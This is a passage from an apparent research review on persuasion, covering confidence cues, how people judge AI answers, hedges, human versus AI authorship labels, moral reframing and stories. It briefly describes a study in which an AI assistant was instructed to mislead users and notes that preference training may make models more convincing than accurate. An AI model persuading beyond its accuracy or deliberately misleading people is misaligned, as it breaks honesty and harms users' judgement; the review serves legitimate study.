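How people interpret confidence can depend on how reflective they are. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured reflectiveness with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective people saw highly confident forecasters as more expert, as the confidence heuristic predicts. More reflective people saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert and tended to take high confidence as a sign of incompetence.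 This difference disappeared when the situation suggested that the outcome was fairly certain.

Reflective people therefore seem to consider how much anyone could know about a question. Nobody can be 95% sure of the result of an evenly matched game, so a forecaster who claims to be is probably a poor one. A reader who thought the same way about ethics might distrust an author who was certain about a contested question, such as the moral status of embryos, but not one who was certain that torturing children for fun is wrong. The experiments covered financial advice, product performance and sports results, so the extension to ethics is untested.

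People can fake moderate confidence as well as certainty. Palmeira and Heath found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next, and that some could even benefit from lowering their average confidence while varying it more. A persuader who knows this could admit doubt on minor points to gain credibility on the main one. This could mislead people who distrust only speakers who sound certain, because they are still judging by tone.

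### How people judge the accuracy of AI answers

AI chatbots usually answer in fluent, assured prose whether or not they are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 Americans to estimate the probability that answers from three AI models were correct. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions, most with an explanation from the model. Participants had little expertise in the subjects and generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

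The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, the probability each assigned to its own answer, scored 0.75 to 0.78. On the usual assumptions, these scores correspond to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

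Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only an answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". Length therefore affected response bias, much as repetition does. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training could make this worse. Developers often train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to prefer detailed explanations, so models may learn to be more convincing than their accuracy justifies.

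The experiment used deliberately difficult questions, which the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time, and the models are now old. Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so people would probably overestimate their accuracy by less. People who can't check an answer would still have to judge it mostly by the explanation.

### Whether hedging helps

One remedy is for a model to flag uncertain answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran an early test with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers based on a 2023 version of Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong, and a fourth saw no AI answers. Of the three, one saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers. Another saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", and the third saw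 no hedges.

People who saw the AI hedge in the first person agreed with it 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people who saw no hedges. They also gave more correct answers (73% against 64%). The impersonal hedge had smaller effects that were not significant. People who saw no AI answers were correct 74% of the time, at least as often as any other group.

It might seem that hedges helped people see which answers were wrong. But the researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedge carried no information about that. Their exploratory figures for right and wrong answers make it possible to calculate d′ and c, treating agreement with a correct answer as a hit and agreement with a wrong one as a false alarm:

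| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge | 92% | 56% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, hedge | 89% | 48% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, no hedge | 95% | 67% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedge | 83% | 52% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

In both groups, a hedge made people stricter without making them more discerning. The d′ values are rough because they come from group averages, and the small drop in d′ in the impersonal group may be due to chance.

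Being stricter helped because so many of the AI's answers were wrong. With the first-person hedge, people lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy on questions the AI got right and gained about 8 on those it got wrong. By these figures, hedging at random improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a quarter of the time.

Hedges may also have led people to check answers more often. Participants in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the others. Searching could improve their judgement on medical facts, but it cannot settle whether a moral premise is true. First-person hedging also made people less willing to use the system, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

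A hedge can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it reflects how reliable the answer is. Steyvers and colleagues showed people explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To simulate a model that reported its confidence honestly, they then kept only the judgments where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these judgments, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. But their own answers became no more accurate, because they did not know enough to find a better answer when they doubted the model's. Someone who only has to approve or reject an argument might benefit more. That would require the model's confidence to track soundness, which nobody can test for contested moral arguments.

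A larger experiment confirms that labels unrelated to accuracy mainly change how readily people accept answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and most people also saw a sign of high or low confidence. People rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62. They also rated correct answers 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so a random label affected ratings about as much as correctness did. High-confidence labels raised the ratings of wrong answers about as much as those of right ones.

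After the researchers revealed the correct answer, errors lowered trust in the chatbot far more than correct answers raised it, and trust fell more when the chatbot had sounded confident. The larger drop fits the calibration hypothesis, but the difference between high and low confidence was small, and part of it may reflect people's greater initial trust in confident answers.

People also interpret confidence labels differently. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so the user did not need to.

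### Assistants that are always wrong

Real users talk to the same assistant many times, which gives them a chance to notice that it is unreliable. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn from an adviser's record, without varying how confident the adviser sounded. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI model instructed to argue for particular answers. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted a reliable assistant's answer 67% of the time and an unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed a consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38% of the time.

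Feedback did not always protect people. In the first experiment, 123 students had four conversations with feedback and then a fifth about a question they were unsure how to answer. Of the students whose assistant had been wrong all four times, 61% were still persuaded by it, against about 40% expected by chance. Across all students, including those with reliable assistants, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

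The students could tell that the bad assistant was often wrong, rating the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers had told the assistant to mislead them, but the students rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9).

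## Who is said to have written the argument

Readers often know, or think they know, who wrote an argument before they read it. Psychologists call it a source effect when people respond differently to the same message because they think it has a different author. A researcher can test for one simply by changing the name above the text.

### Expertise, trustworthiness and group membership

*The continued influence effect and situation models*, a study of how misinformation survives correction, defines source credibility as a source's "perceived willingness and capability" to give reliable information. Capability is expertise and willingness is trustworthiness, and a source can have one without the other. A toxicologist who works for a pesticide company may know whether the product is safe but have a reason not to say so, while an honest neighbour may not know. Readers may also favour an author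 who belongs to their party or church, even if that author is no better informed or more honest than anyone else. In experiments on AI, the shared group may simply be humanity.

Hovland and Weiss (1951) ran the classic experiment on credibility, in which they attributed identical articles to sources that people trusted or distrusted. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, one article argued that shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. People agreed more when they thought it came from a medical journal than from a popular magazine. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, perhaps because people remembered the article better than its source. Pornpitakpan (2004), in *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility*, reviewed five decades of research and concluded that credible sources are generally more persuasive, though credibility can be a liability under some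 conditions. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites a meta-analysis that put the advantage at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations immediately after reading, which is about as large as the effect of repetition on truth ratings.

An expert's word can be good evidence for a factual premise, but it has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows. People still seem to let it affect that judgment. Copeland, Gunawan and Bies-Hernandez (2010), in *Source credibility and syllogistic reasoning*, gave people two statements and a conclusion attributed to one of two sources. In their second experiment, people accepted conclusions more often from a Harvard psychologist than from a mechanic. *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations* warns that this result needs replicating, and it found a different pattern in its own data. People judged syllogisms about mechanical phenomena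 most accurately when they thought scientists had supplied the conclusions, but the source made no difference to accuracy for syllogisms about living things and their intentions.

### Fallacies under a human label

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested whether a label can hide bad reasoning. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories, on a scale from 1 (not at all logically accurate) to 5 (completely). Half the comments contained one of eight common fallacies. In one, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people there should stick to the tradition. The researchers chose fairly neutral subjects, such as digital rights and the environment, to keep politics out of the ratings.

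Only the stated author varied between groups. In the instructions, one group read that a human had written all the comments, and another that an AI had. A third group read that the author was a human with AI assistance, a fourth that it was an AI with human assistance, and a fifth read nothing about the author. At the end, people also rated how much they trusted the commenter, again from 1 to 5.

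| Stated author | Comments without a fallacy | Comments with a fallacy | Gap | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 | 2.83 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 | 3.69 |

The label made no significant difference to the ratings of good comments. But people who thought a human was the main author rated the fallacious ones almost a point higher than people who saw no label did. This interaction between label and fallacy was large and significant (partial η² = .44, p < .001).

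This pattern differs from most of the cue effects described so far, which mainly made people readier to accept whatever they read. If the human label had worked the same way, it would have raised the ratings of the good comments too, since those ratings were about 3.8 out of 5 and had room to rise. Nahar and colleagues did not calculate d′, which the gap between two average ratings does not measure, but the results look much more like a loss of discriminability than a shift in response bias.

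People's judgment changed when they were told that a human had written the text. The AI label made little difference, so the effect does not seem to be distrust of AI. People who saw that label rated the fallacies 2.53, against 2.40 for people who saw no label, and the difference was not significant.

People in the two groups that credited a human first spent about 25 minutes on the comments, compared with about 28 minutes in the other groups (p < .01). Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that they relied more on quick impressions, which fits the elaboration likelihood model. But they may also have spent less time because they noticed fewer faults, since someone who notices a fault may need longer to decide how much it matters.

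People's confidence in their own ratings averaged about 3.9 out of 5 for both good and bad comments and did not differ significantly between labels. Only the group without a label was less sure about the fallacies, and the difference was small (3.82 against 3.93). Asking evaluators how sure they were would therefore not have revealed who was missing the faults.

The comments came from an existing dataset, and people had written all of them with AI assistance. "Human with AI assistance" was therefore the true label, but readers were much worse at spotting fallacies with it than with no label. When asked how they thought the comments had been written, readers who saw this label described human ideas that an AI had polished, while those who saw "AI with human assistance" described AI ideas that a human had refined. Readers seem to care mainly about whose ideas they are reading.

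Three language models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) rated the same comments under the same labels, and their ratings did not differ reliably between labels. But all three separated good comments from fallacious ones less than people who saw no label did. Depending on the label, the gap between the ratings of good and fallacious comments was 1.17 to 1.34 for Gemini, 0.65 to 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. The models were also more confident than people. People were relatively generous to hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while the models were relatively generous to appeals to nature and tradition. Because their mistakes differed, Nahar and colleagues suggest using models as a check on human judgment.

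I expect the human-label effect to shrink in a replication, though probably not to disappear. A few words about the author moved ratings by 0.95 points, about six times as much as the random confidence labels did in the study by Warren and colleagues. Expert annotators disagreed considerably about which comments in the dataset were fallacious, and half of the comments people saw contained a fallacy, far more than they would normally meet. However, the effect did hold among people who correctly recalled their label.

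### Labels on persuasive messages

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) asked 1,601 Americans to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading a message in favour of it. The study took place in July 2024 and covered four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some people that an expert AI model had generated the message, others that a policy expert had written it, and the rest nothing about the author.

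Support rose by 9.74 points on average. It rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, but the difference was not significant (95% interval from 2.89 less to 0.80 more). The results with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points. The labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they would share it.

About 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so the null result can't be explained by everyone ignoring the label. However, the interval includes the possibility that an AI label reduces a message's effect of roughly 10 points by almost 3. The difference grew to 1.82 points when the researchers excluded people who did not believe the label (p = .063), but that comparison is less reliable because doubters may differ from believers in other ways. Older people also responded somewhat worse to the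 AI label than to the human one.

Other research also suggests that the average effect on attitudes is small. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators did equally well at changing attitudes and behaviour, and AI did worse only at changing people's stated intentions.

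### Moral judgments and guesses about their author

Unlike the two experiments above, *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used moral dilemmas. (Qian works at Google DeepMind.) The researchers gave 60 scenarios to 30 people and to two versions of GPT-3.5, and collected a yes-or-no judgment and a written justification for each. Some scenarios had no moral content, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were impersonal dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway boxcar towards one person to save five, or personal ones, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

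Another 230 people then read a sample of the responses. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, with a small bonus for correct guesses, and said whether they agreed with its judgment and its justification. They guessed correctly 64% of the time for the older model's set of responses and 71% of the time for the newer model's set.

Raters agreed more with the human responses on non-moral questions and more with the AI responses on personal dilemmas, though the preference for AI was significant only for the newer model. But they consistently agreed more with responses they *believed* were human. With the two models combined, this difference was 0.67 standard deviations for non-moral questions, 0.31 for impersonal dilemmas and 0.50 for personal ones. On personal dilemmas, the hardest kind, people therefore tended to prefer the AI's reasoning but attribute reasoning they liked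 to humans.

Garcia and colleagues explain this by group membership. People favour their own group even when the division into groups is arbitrary, and the bias may be stronger when moral values are at stake. But the raters were not assigned author labels. They formed their own beliefs about the author after reading the text, so disagreeing with it could have led them to guess "AI", rather than the guess leading them to disagree. *Whom to trust?*, a paper on how people infer credibility, describes experiments in which a plausible message made its source seem more credible.

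The wording of the responses makes this reversal fairly likely. Raters tended to disagree with justifications that contained words such as "lives" and "save", which suggest cost-benefit reasoning. They still treated such words as signs of AI after the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's responses to look more human, though the models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several. A rater who rejects cost-benefit reasoning and expects it from a machine would disagree with a response that seems to use it and guess "AI", even if the guess did not influence the disagreement. The study is therefore good evidence that disagreeing with a moral judgment and guessing "AI" go together, but weak evidence that an AI label would make a moral argument less acceptable.

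### Why the results differ

The results of Nahar and Gallegos conflict less than they appear to. Gallegos and colleagues used messages that were deliberately logical and evidence-based, with the errors removed. These resemble the good comments in the Nahar experiment, where the label made no difference either. Stated authorship may matter mainly when a message contains a fault that readers could miss. Testing this would take an experiment that put both labels on sound and unsound messages and measured how much people's views changed.

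The effect of an AI label also depends on what researchers measure. Gallegos and colleagues asked people about a policy, and someone who has just read good evidence for it may not think about the author when answering. Questions about the text or its author bring the author to mind. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but rated the advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it. In another experiment, people judged arguments less persuasive with an AI label than with a human one, especially when the human was an expert. AI labels therefore seem to lower people's ratings of a message or its source more often than they reduce the message's effect on people.

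*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* reports an exception, a study by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell further when they thought they were talking to a human.

The wording of the label may explain some of the remaining differences. Gallegos and colleagues called both the human and the machine experts, so their labels differed only in which of the two had written the argument. Nahar and colleagues did not mention expertise, so people could make their own assumptions about what a human commenter or an AI would know.

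AI labels have a clearer effect with pictures. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. That is reasonable, because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it. But an argument supports its conclusion equally well whoever wrote it, unless its premises rest on the author's word.

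### Arguing back

Unlike someone reading a message, a person in a conversation can reply with objections. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the person's starting position.

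People who thought they were talking to an AI were more persuaded. They also expressed less disagreement, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own view. Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many said that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed. People get some satisfaction from changing another person's mind, so arguing with something that can't change its mind seems pointless. But arguing makes people produce reasons for what they already think, which strengthens their resistance to persuasion.

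Tomaino and Jung tested this explanation by telling participants that the AI could be persuaded, or by giving them the explicit goal of persuading their partner. In both cases people argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. When participants got a message they could not reply to, the AI lost its advantage over the supposed human. That fits the null result of Gallegos and colleagues, whose participants could not reply either.

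Others have found similar effects but explained them differently. Reason magazine reports a trial of debates with GPT-4 in which people agreed more with their opponent if they believed it was an AI. The researchers speculated that conceding to a machine hurts people's pride less. That comparison has the same weakness as Garcia's, since it depends on what people believed rather than what the researchers told them. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to opposing messages when told an AI wrote them. People thought AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

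Tormala and Lu's explanation is about expertise and trustworthiness, while Tomaino's is about whether a reply is worth the effort. If people simply trusted AI more, it should have kept its advantage in the one-way messages. Tomaino found that it didn't, which is some evidence that credibility isn't the full explanation. But people may well be more willing to listen to an AI without being more persuaded by it, and few people have strong views to defend about exercise times.

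Arguing less is different from deferring to AI moral advice, because Tomaino's participants did not seem to treat the AI as an authority. It is also not necessarily a mistake, since someone who argues back may find the false premise in a bad argument, or may only find new reasons for an opinion that was already wrong. Tomaino's studies can't show which happens more often, because they measured persuasion on matters of taste, where neither side was right.

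An evaluator who reads a finished moral argument is much like the people who got a one-way message, so knowing that an AI wrote it may do little harm to their judgment. Evaluators who discuss the argument with the model are more likely to keep objections to themselves. Telling them to try to change the model's mind would probably make them object more, but no one has tested whether they would then find more of the real flaws.

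## Moral reframing and narrative persuasion

Moral reframing and narrative persuasion change what the reader has to think about, whereas a persuader can add a distinguished author's name or a more confident tone without changing the argument. Moral reframing is arguing for a position on the basis of the audience's moral values, usually when that audience would otherwise reject the position. Narrative persuasion is changing people's beliefs by telling them a story.

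### One policy argued from two sets of values

Most research on reframing relies on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In American surveys, liberals put more weight on care and fairness than conservatives do, and less on loyalty, authority and purity.

Feinberg and Willer (2015), in *From Gulf to Bridge*, wrote two newspaper-style articles in favour of high military spending. In simplified form, these were the arguments:

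- **From loyalty and authority:** We ought to pay for whatever unites the country and keeps it the greatest in the world. High military spending does that. So we ought to keep military spending high.
- **From fairness:** We ought to pay for whatever helps disadvantaged people escape poverty and reach equal standing. High military spending does that. So we ought to keep military spending high.

Both arguments are valid and have the same conclusion. Each of 306 volunteers read one of the articles. Liberals who read the fairness article supported high military spending 0.52 points more on a five-point scale than liberals who read the other one, and rated their article 0.93 points more persuasive. Conservatives supported the policy about equally whichever article they read.

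The fairness article made a different factual claim, that the military helps poor people, although the military budget and the threats facing the country had not changed. Liberals who read it were more inclined to see the military that way, which statistically accounted for some of their extra support. Reframing therefore replaces the premises of the argument, so it is not strictly a cue. If the claim about poverty is true, it gives a reader who cares about equality a real reason to support the policy. The argument is still weak, because the same money might help poor people more if the government spent it on schools.

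Feinberg and Willer tested four policies this way. The table shows how much more the target audience supported each policy after the reframed article, on a five-point scale.

| Policy (participants) | Reframed argument | Audience | Compared with the usual argument | Compared with an unrelated article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act (258) | Uninsured people mean more diseased Americans (purity) | Conservatives | +0.38 | not tested |
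| High military spending (306) | The military helps the disadvantaged (fairness) | Liberals | +0.52 | not tested |
| Same-sex marriage (261) | Same-sex couples are proud, patriotic Americans (loyalty) | Conservatives | +0.58 | +0.52 |
| English as official language (278) | It helps immigrants avoid discrimination (fairness) | Liberals | not tested | +0.42 |

The estimates for conservatives describe people one standard deviation to the right of the average participant. Because the samples leaned left, these people were not very conservative. In the health care experiment, that is a score of about 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate. In one case, reframing also lowered support among liberals, who supported same-sex marriage slightly less after the loyalty article than after the fairness one (0.44 points, p = .049).

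The best-known experiment on reframing is about the environment. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) gave 308 Americans either the usual message about the harm people do to nature, a reframed message about how contaminated nature has become, or a text about the history of neckties. Conservatives who read the reframed message were more pro-environmental than those who read the usual one (by 0.60 points) or the necktie text (by 0.39), and they no longer differed significantly from liberals. Conservatives who read the usual message therefore scored about 0.2 points below those who read about neckties, which accounts for perhaps a third of the reframed message's advantage over the usual one.

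The two environmental messages also pointed to different problems. The pictures in the contamination message included a person drinking dirty water and a city under a cloud of pollution, while those in the harm message showed tree stumps, a barren reef and land cracked by drought. A reader with no special concern for purity might think dirty drinking water is the better reason to act. The contamination message aroused more disgust, especially among conservatives, and this partly accounted for its effect. But the experiment cannot show how much of the effect was due to the appeal to purity and how much to the different facts.

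### Later tests of reframing

Several larger or more careful studies have since had disappointing results. Kim, Hammond and Milfont (2023), in *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*, wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity. In a pilot study, about two-thirds of readers correctly identified the value behind each message. But among 705 American adults, none of the messages narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives more than an ordinary environmental message did. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated an experiment from Wolsko and colleagues' 2016 paper, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*. In two studies, appeals to conservative values did not bridge the gap either.

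The largest test is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Feinberg and Willer co-authored. It tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects varied little between supporters of different parties, contrary to theories that predict targeted messages will work best on their target group.

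According to a summary by ScienceUpFirst, a message about protecting the purity of American land was among the more effective ones. So the message may well work, but probably not because it matches conservative values in particular.

Researchers may also have been wrong about what those values are. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, asked people about their values instead of inferring them from their politics. Across three experiments with 3,455 participants, most liberals and most conservatives had the same top value, care and compassion. Climate messages that appealed to a person's actual top value modestly increased outcomes such as climate concern and support for climate policies. Messages based on a wrong guess about that value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

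This might explain some of the failures, and it fits the wider evidence on matching messages to people. In a dissertation, Joyal-Desmarais combined 604 experiments that matched messages to people's motives, not only moral ones, and found an average effect of about r = .20. It also fits a field experiment on abortion described in the review *Moral reframing* (Feinberg and Willer, 2019). Door-to-door canvassers were persuasive when they first drew out a moral value from the resident and then argued from it. Reframing probably works a little when it appeals to a value the person really holds, but a person's politics is a poor guide to which values they hold.

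An AI system can ask people about their values or infer them from a conversation, so it may misjudge those values less often than a campaigner who knows only how someone votes. The early evidence on reframing by AI is mostly indirect. Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared arguments by Claude 3 Opus, an older model, with human-written arguments on the same topics. The model's arguments used more moral language but were about equally persuasive. Neither set was tailored to the reader's values, so the comparison is weak evidence about reframing. Carrasco-Farré also cites four studies by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that a language model tailored to a person's psychological profile were more influential than untailored ones. In later experiments on AI persuasion, however, tailoring seems to have mattered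 less than how much factual information a message contained.

### Whether moral arguments harden attitudes

A moral argument might change someone's mind and also make the new opinion harder to shift. In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments, using messages against police surveillance technology or against algorithms that select job applicants. Some people read moral arguments, for example that the algorithms are biased and harmful. Others read practical ones, that the technology is expensive and inefficient. A control group read a neutral description. The researchers measured how strongly people opposed the technology and their moral conviction, or how closely they connect their position to their beliefs about right and wrong. The table shows the differences from the control group in standard deviations.

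| | Opposition after moral message | Opposition after practical message | Moral conviction after moral message | Moral conviction after practical message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (2,151 people) | +0.44 | +0.43 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590 people) | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm, repeated (1,015 people) | +0.78 | +0.67 | +0.55 | −0.20 |

The moral and practical messages changed people's attitudes by similar amounts, but the moral message strengthened moral conviction and the practical one tended to weaken it, a difference that measuring attitudes alone would not have shown.

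In the last experiment, people also played a game for real money with someone who held the opposite view. They chose among six policies, from full use of the algorithm to none, and reached a deal only if both players chose the same one. People who had read the moral message offered their opponent slightly less than the control group (by 0.16 standard deviations). They also gave more support to a politician who refused to compromise. Practical messages did not make people significantly more willing to compromise in the game.

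These experiments compared moral arguments with practical ones, so they did not directly test whether reframed arguments, which are matched to the audience's values, have the same side effect. They probably do, because reframed arguments are also moral arguments. If so, a reader who has accepted a bad moral argument could be harder to correct with practical evidence. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*, by Luttrell and colleagues, is consistent with this. The more people's attitudes rested on moral considerations, the better a moral appeal worked compared with a non-moral one, and the non-moral appeal worked better for people whose attitudes had less of a moral basis.

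### How stories persuade

Stories can persuade without stating a conclusion. Psychologists attribute much of this effect to transportation, the experience of being absorbed in a story. A transported reader pictures the events, reacts emotionally to the characters and pays little attention to anything else.

Transportation may reduce counterarguing, in which people silently object to what they read. Readers following a plot have less attention left for finding faults, and stopping to object would spoil the story. A story also often implies its claims, so the reader has no stated premise to dispute. A transported reader takes neither of the elaboration likelihood model's two routes, because they are thinking hard about the characters rather than the argument.

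Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, tested this with a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall. Readers who were more transported agreed more with beliefs the story suggested, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. In another experiment, 69 people marked any parts of a story that rang false to them, and transported readers marked fewer. That might mean transportation makes people less critical, or only that people who notice false notes find it harder to get absorbed. A further experiment with 258 people helps to separate these explanations, because instructions that made readers less transported also weakened the beliefs the story suggested. It generally made no difference whether the researchers presented a story as fact or as fiction.

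Stories have a modest effect on average. Braddock and Dillard's 2016 meta-analysis found correlations of .17 between reading a story and beliefs that agreed with it, .19 for attitudes, .17 for intentions and .23 for behaviour, though the last figure rests on only a few studies. These figures compare people who read a story with people who did not, so they do not show that stories work better than arguments. Zebregs and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of health messages compared stories with statistics directly, and found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes while stories had more influence on intentions.

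The best field evidence comes from conversations. Kalla and Broockman (2020) ran three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 American voters, about unauthorised immigrants in one experiment and transgender people in the others. In the immigration experiment, some canvassers only gave arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters without judging them. Arguments alone had no effect. Conversations that included stories reduced hostile attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. This is small, but lasting effects of any size are rare in studies of political persuasion. Telling their own stories and being listened to may matter as much to voters as hearing the canvasser's, so the result does not show that reading a story would have the same effect.

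Stories can also change what people think of the speaker. Kubin and colleagues found that political opponents respect a moral belief more when the speaker supports it with personal experience than with facts, though they may respect the belief without agreeing with it.

### Stories and philosophical arguments for giving to charity

Charitable giving is a good test of persuasion because researchers can measure what people give as well as what they say about a text. In *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, Lindauer and colleagues (2020) based their argument on a famous one by the philosopher Peter Singer, a co-author. Singer argues that anyone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and that people ought to make similar sacrifices for children in distant countries. Lindauer and colleagues added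 that the tendency to care more about nearby victims evolved and is not a good moral reason to favor them.

Other participants saw an emotional appeal based on a picture of a single child in need. Both appeals increased donations, and their effects did not differ significantly. Combining them did not increase donations significantly more than using one alone, although the researchers had predicted it would. The emotional appeal had little plot, so the study compared an argument with a picture of one victim more than with a full story.

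Schwitzgebel, McVey and May compared arguments with real narratives in *Engaging Charitable Giving*. In four experiments, people read a philosophical argument, a story about a child whose life had improved because of donations, both, or an unrelated or neutral control text. In three of the experiments, participants had a 10% chance of winning $10 and could promise some of it to charity. Participants who read certain stories or arguments promised about $1 more on average than those who read the control texts, but other stories and arguments did not have this effect.

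The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman also ran a contest for a philosophical argument that would increase donations. Lindauer and Singer won with an argument about trachoma, an infection that can blind people. They wrote that as little as $25 can prevent someone from going blind, and that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight. They reasoned that the suffering of a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much as the suffering of one's own child, so it is good to give.

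The trachoma argument is easy to check, because the $25 figure is a factual claim and the moral premise is so modest that few people would deny it. But a parent who reads the argument also has to imagine their own child going blind, much as Singer's original argument makes the reader picture a child drowning. The contest showed that the text worked but not which part was responsible. Philosophical arguments often contain short stories, and an argument differs from a story partly in that the author states the principle the story is meant to support.

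### When a borrowed premise becomes a flaw

Reframing has a good defence, because a conclusion can follow from many premises and a speaker has to start from something the listener accepts. John Locke described this as trying to "press a man with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions". If a conservative already believes that patriots deserve respect, pointing out that many same-sex couples are patriots may correct an oversight. John Rawls also allowed arguments from other people's convictions in political debate, as long as the speaker is open about not sharing them.

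Most people do not use moral reframing without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer offered a chance of a bonus for persuading the other side, only 9% of liberals and 8% of conservatives wrote an argument that appealed to their opponents' values. Most recognised a reframed argument as the more persuasive one when they saw it, but 20% of the liberals who recognised this, and 6% of the conservatives, would not have sent it. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, surveyed 249 American liberals and traced opposition to the technique to concerns about integrity.

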